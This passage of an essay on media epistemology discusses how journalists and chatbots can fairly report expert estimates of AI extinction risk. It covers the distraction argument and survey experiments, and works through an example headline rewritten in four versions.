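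Gerken also wants reporters to explain the evidence, not just count the experts on each side. If a drug has passed a randomised trial, for example, they should say so and explain why such a trial is good evidence. Cardiff University's *What type of deference to science do we owe each other?* connects a later version of his rule, from *Scientific Testimony* (2022), with democracy. If people understand a little about why scientists believe something, they can use it in public debate without becoming experts.

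Under this rule, a reporter who cites Hubinger's figure would say that it is the personal judgement of someone who works on the problem, based partly on experience with existing models and partly on arguments about future ones, and not on statistics or a tested theory. The reporter would also have to apply the rule to the other side. A reporter who correctly writes that "there is no scientific proof that AI will kill everyone" favours the sceptics if they leave out that there is also no scientific proof that people could control a superintelligence.

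The rule is harder to follow here than in Gerken's examples, because much of the case on either side is argument rather than experiment. A reporter who has to judge how strong the arguments are is doing philosophy, and may do it badly, but she can at least say which premises researchers have been able to test.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* follows something like Gerken's rule when it calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous". The phrase describes the state of the evidence without giving odds, so neither believers nor sceptics can fairly quote it as support. But the phrase alone doesn't show which step of the argument is unclear. Loss of control also isn't the same as extinction, so a journalist who summarises the report as "experts unsure whether AI will kill us" is describing a different risk.

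Schipani suggests in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science* that when experts disagree, reporters can check whether scientists are responding properly to the evidence and to the public's values. A journalist can't work out whether 10% is the right number, but she can find out what Hubinger and Marcus each expected of AI models five years ago, how those expectations turned out, and whether either man changed his mind in response. Most readers would learn more from that than from another report that the two men disagree.

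### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that careful wording doesn't solve the problem, because any coverage of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI is doing already. Swoboda and colleagues set out this *distraction argument* in premises:

1. Talk about existential risk from AI has the following effects:
   - it increases hype and investment
   - technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves
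   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
   - political leaders concentrate on laws about future AI
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.

Therefore, talk about existential risk distracts from dealing with those harms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation and could have caused both the investment and the worry. Executives have dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

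They also doubt the second premise, since attention isn't always a fixed quantity and rules for today's systems may make future ones safer. They grant that some trade-offs are possible. For example, a regulator worried mainly about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which might do nothing to stop a superintelligence. But they judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

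One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so readers should look at the evidence rather than trust the verdict. Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024. The last item on the list has become easier to defend since Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. One bill doesn't show that attention to superintelligence has led politicians to neglect deepfakes, but it would no longer be fair to say that they ignore the subject.

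Marcus makes a version of the first claim when he writes that investors put in billions more each time someone raises the alarm. The two may go together, but impressive new models both attract investors and frighten people, so one would expect the same pattern even if the alarm had no effect on investment.

#### What happened to people who read the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction make people worry less about present harms, which is one part of the distraction argument. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

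Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

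Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The larger third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. Its participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

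This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the distraction argument as a whole. Five headlines in a survey are very different from three years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but they recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and such people may follow technology more closely than most. Failing to find a consistent effect also doesn't rule out a small one.

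More importantly, the experiments measured what members of the public worry about, not how newspapers and parliaments divide their limited space and time. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" take attention from present problems. The qualifier "automatically" seems about right, because an editor who runs the extinction story on the front page may have to drop the one about biased hiring software.

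Warning people about extinction may be a poor way to make them worry about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for communications and policy organisations, say that campaigns based on existential risk have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is advice about what moves people. A campaigner who fears extinction most but talks only about jobs might win more support, but her audience wouldn't know why she wanted the law she was asking them to support.

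### When people ask an AI system

Many people will ask a chatbot about extinction risk instead of reading about it in a newspaper. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution publicly describe how the two companies' assistants should behave. Under both, an assistant should give a fair account of questions on which informed people disagree, but it does not have to treat well-supported and baseless claims equally. This is close to Gerken's rule and leaves the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which parts of the extinction argument are open questions and how well supported each is.

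In this case the companies making that decision have an interest in the answer. A low estimate of the risk might reassure customers and regulators, and a high one might make the product seem powerful. Readers who distrust one newspaper's account of Anthropic can buy another newspaper, but everyone who asks Anthropic's assistant about Anthropic's products gets an answer shaped by the company's training. They have no easy way to tell how the training affected it.

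An assistant may also just repeat the results of earlier surveys of researchers, as Kauk suspects language models do. A user who asks for a probability and gets "about 10%" may take this for an independent assessment. If she posts the figure online, it may end up in the training data of the next model.

An assistant's answer would be more useful if it said that the median researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10%, that superforecasters have given much lower figures for extinction, and that the company behind the assistant has a stake in the matter. The user could check each of these. Outside researchers could test assistants for bias by asking the question in a frightened tone, then in a mocking one, and comparing the answers. A fair assistant might reasonably adjust its tone to the user's, but it should describe the evidence the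 same way each time.

### One headline, four versions

Suppose a newspaper prints the headline "10% chance AI will wipe out humanity, experts warn" above a story about Hubinger's post. He wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The headline attributes one man's view to several experts, presents his lower limit as an estimate and leaves out the timeframe. "Warn" also suggests that the newspaper agrees with him, because people don't usually say that someone warned of a danger unless they think the danger is real.

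Here are four ways to rewrite it:

| Version | Headline | What the newspaper vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Anthropic researcher puts chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10% | Hubinger said this |
| Explanation | Why one Anthropic researcher fears extinction: he expects AI to build smarter AI and sees no plan for controlling it | These are his reasons, fairly stated |
| Conditional claim | If companies build superintelligence before anyone can control its aims, it could kill everyone | Such a machine would be that dangerous, whether or not anyone builds it |
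| Endorsement | AI has a more than 10% chance of killing us all within ten years | The estimate is right |

The report would be true even if Hubinger were completely wrong about AI. But the newspaper picked his opinion out of thousands, which Levy would say lends him some credibility, so the story under the headline should tell readers what other informed people think. CBS News used a headline of this kind, "Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'". It is close to what Hubinger wrote but leaves out the ten years. Putting "chance" and "could" together also lets a reader think the 10% is the chance of AI becoming *able* to kill everyone.

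A reporter can accidentally endorse a claim when explaining why someone believes it. If she writes that Hubinger fears extinction because nobody can control a superintelligence, she has herself asserted that nobody can. Writing "because he thinks nobody can control a superintelligence" attributes the claim to him.

Even the cautious-sounding conditional claim commits the newspaper to the premises that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might want everyone dead and might succeed in killing them. Sceptics reject both premises, and Marcus would object to the conditional claim as firmly as he objects to the endorsement.

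Other conditionals commit a speaker only to arithmetic. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1%. If Hubinger is right, an American is more than ten times as likely to die in an AI catastrophe within ten years as ever to die in a crash. Someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is absurd could say this truthfully, but many listeners would remember the comparison and forget the "if". A fair speaker would add that if the superforecasters of 2022 are right, extinction by AI before 2100 is less than half as likely as dying in a crash. Giving both conditionals makes it clear that the comparison depends on whose estimate one believes.

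Only the fourth headline requires the newspaper to have evidence for the number. A journalist who has read only Hubinger's post can write the first headline but has no basis for the fourth. She would have no better basis for "AI won't kill us all", which is also an endorsement. Marcus's own headline is an endorsement of this kind, though he gives his reasons below it.

#### A longer version

With a little more space, a reporter could write something like this:

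> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He considers the risk from today's systems low, but worries that AI will build far more capable AI, and says nobody yet has a plan for making such a system pursue its developers' intended aims. Researchers disagree about whether such a system would develop dangerous aims and whether it could kill everyone if it did. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, says he has never seen a convincing account of how that would happen. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with good records gave a median estimate of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100.

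In a public account that presents the case without endorsing it, every number has a named source and a date. The account identifies the disputed premises so that readers can look for evidence on them, instead of just calling the case "controversial", which conveys only that people disagree.

The paragraph contains no story about how the world ends. Such stories show what a speaker has in mind and let critics look for the step that wouldn't work, but a scenario such as "AI 2027" follows only one route among many. A broadcaster that dramatises it, with its engineered diseases and drones, should tell viewers that it is an illustration, whether its writers attach a probability to it, and who disagrees.

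A reporter also has to choose which reply to include. The easiest one to find is that machines have no desires, but people who take extinction seriously answered that long ago. Marcus's objection is a better choice because it targets a step that defenders still find hard to explain. A story about Marcus should likewise tell readers that RAND's researchers examined three routes to extinction and couldn't rule out any of them.

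It also seems to help if the reply comes from someone who believes it. Peters and Nottelmann describe an experiment by Nemeth and colleagues in which 47 people took part in group discussions about how much compensation an accident victim should get. One member of each group was working for the researchers and argued from a script for a high sum. Some groups took her for a real dissenter, while others knew she was playing devil's advocate. She made the same arguments in both cases, but people who thought she meant them came up with more thoughts on both sides. This was a single small study about an injury claim, but it gives a producer some reason to ring a real sceptic or believer before asking the presenter to put the other side.
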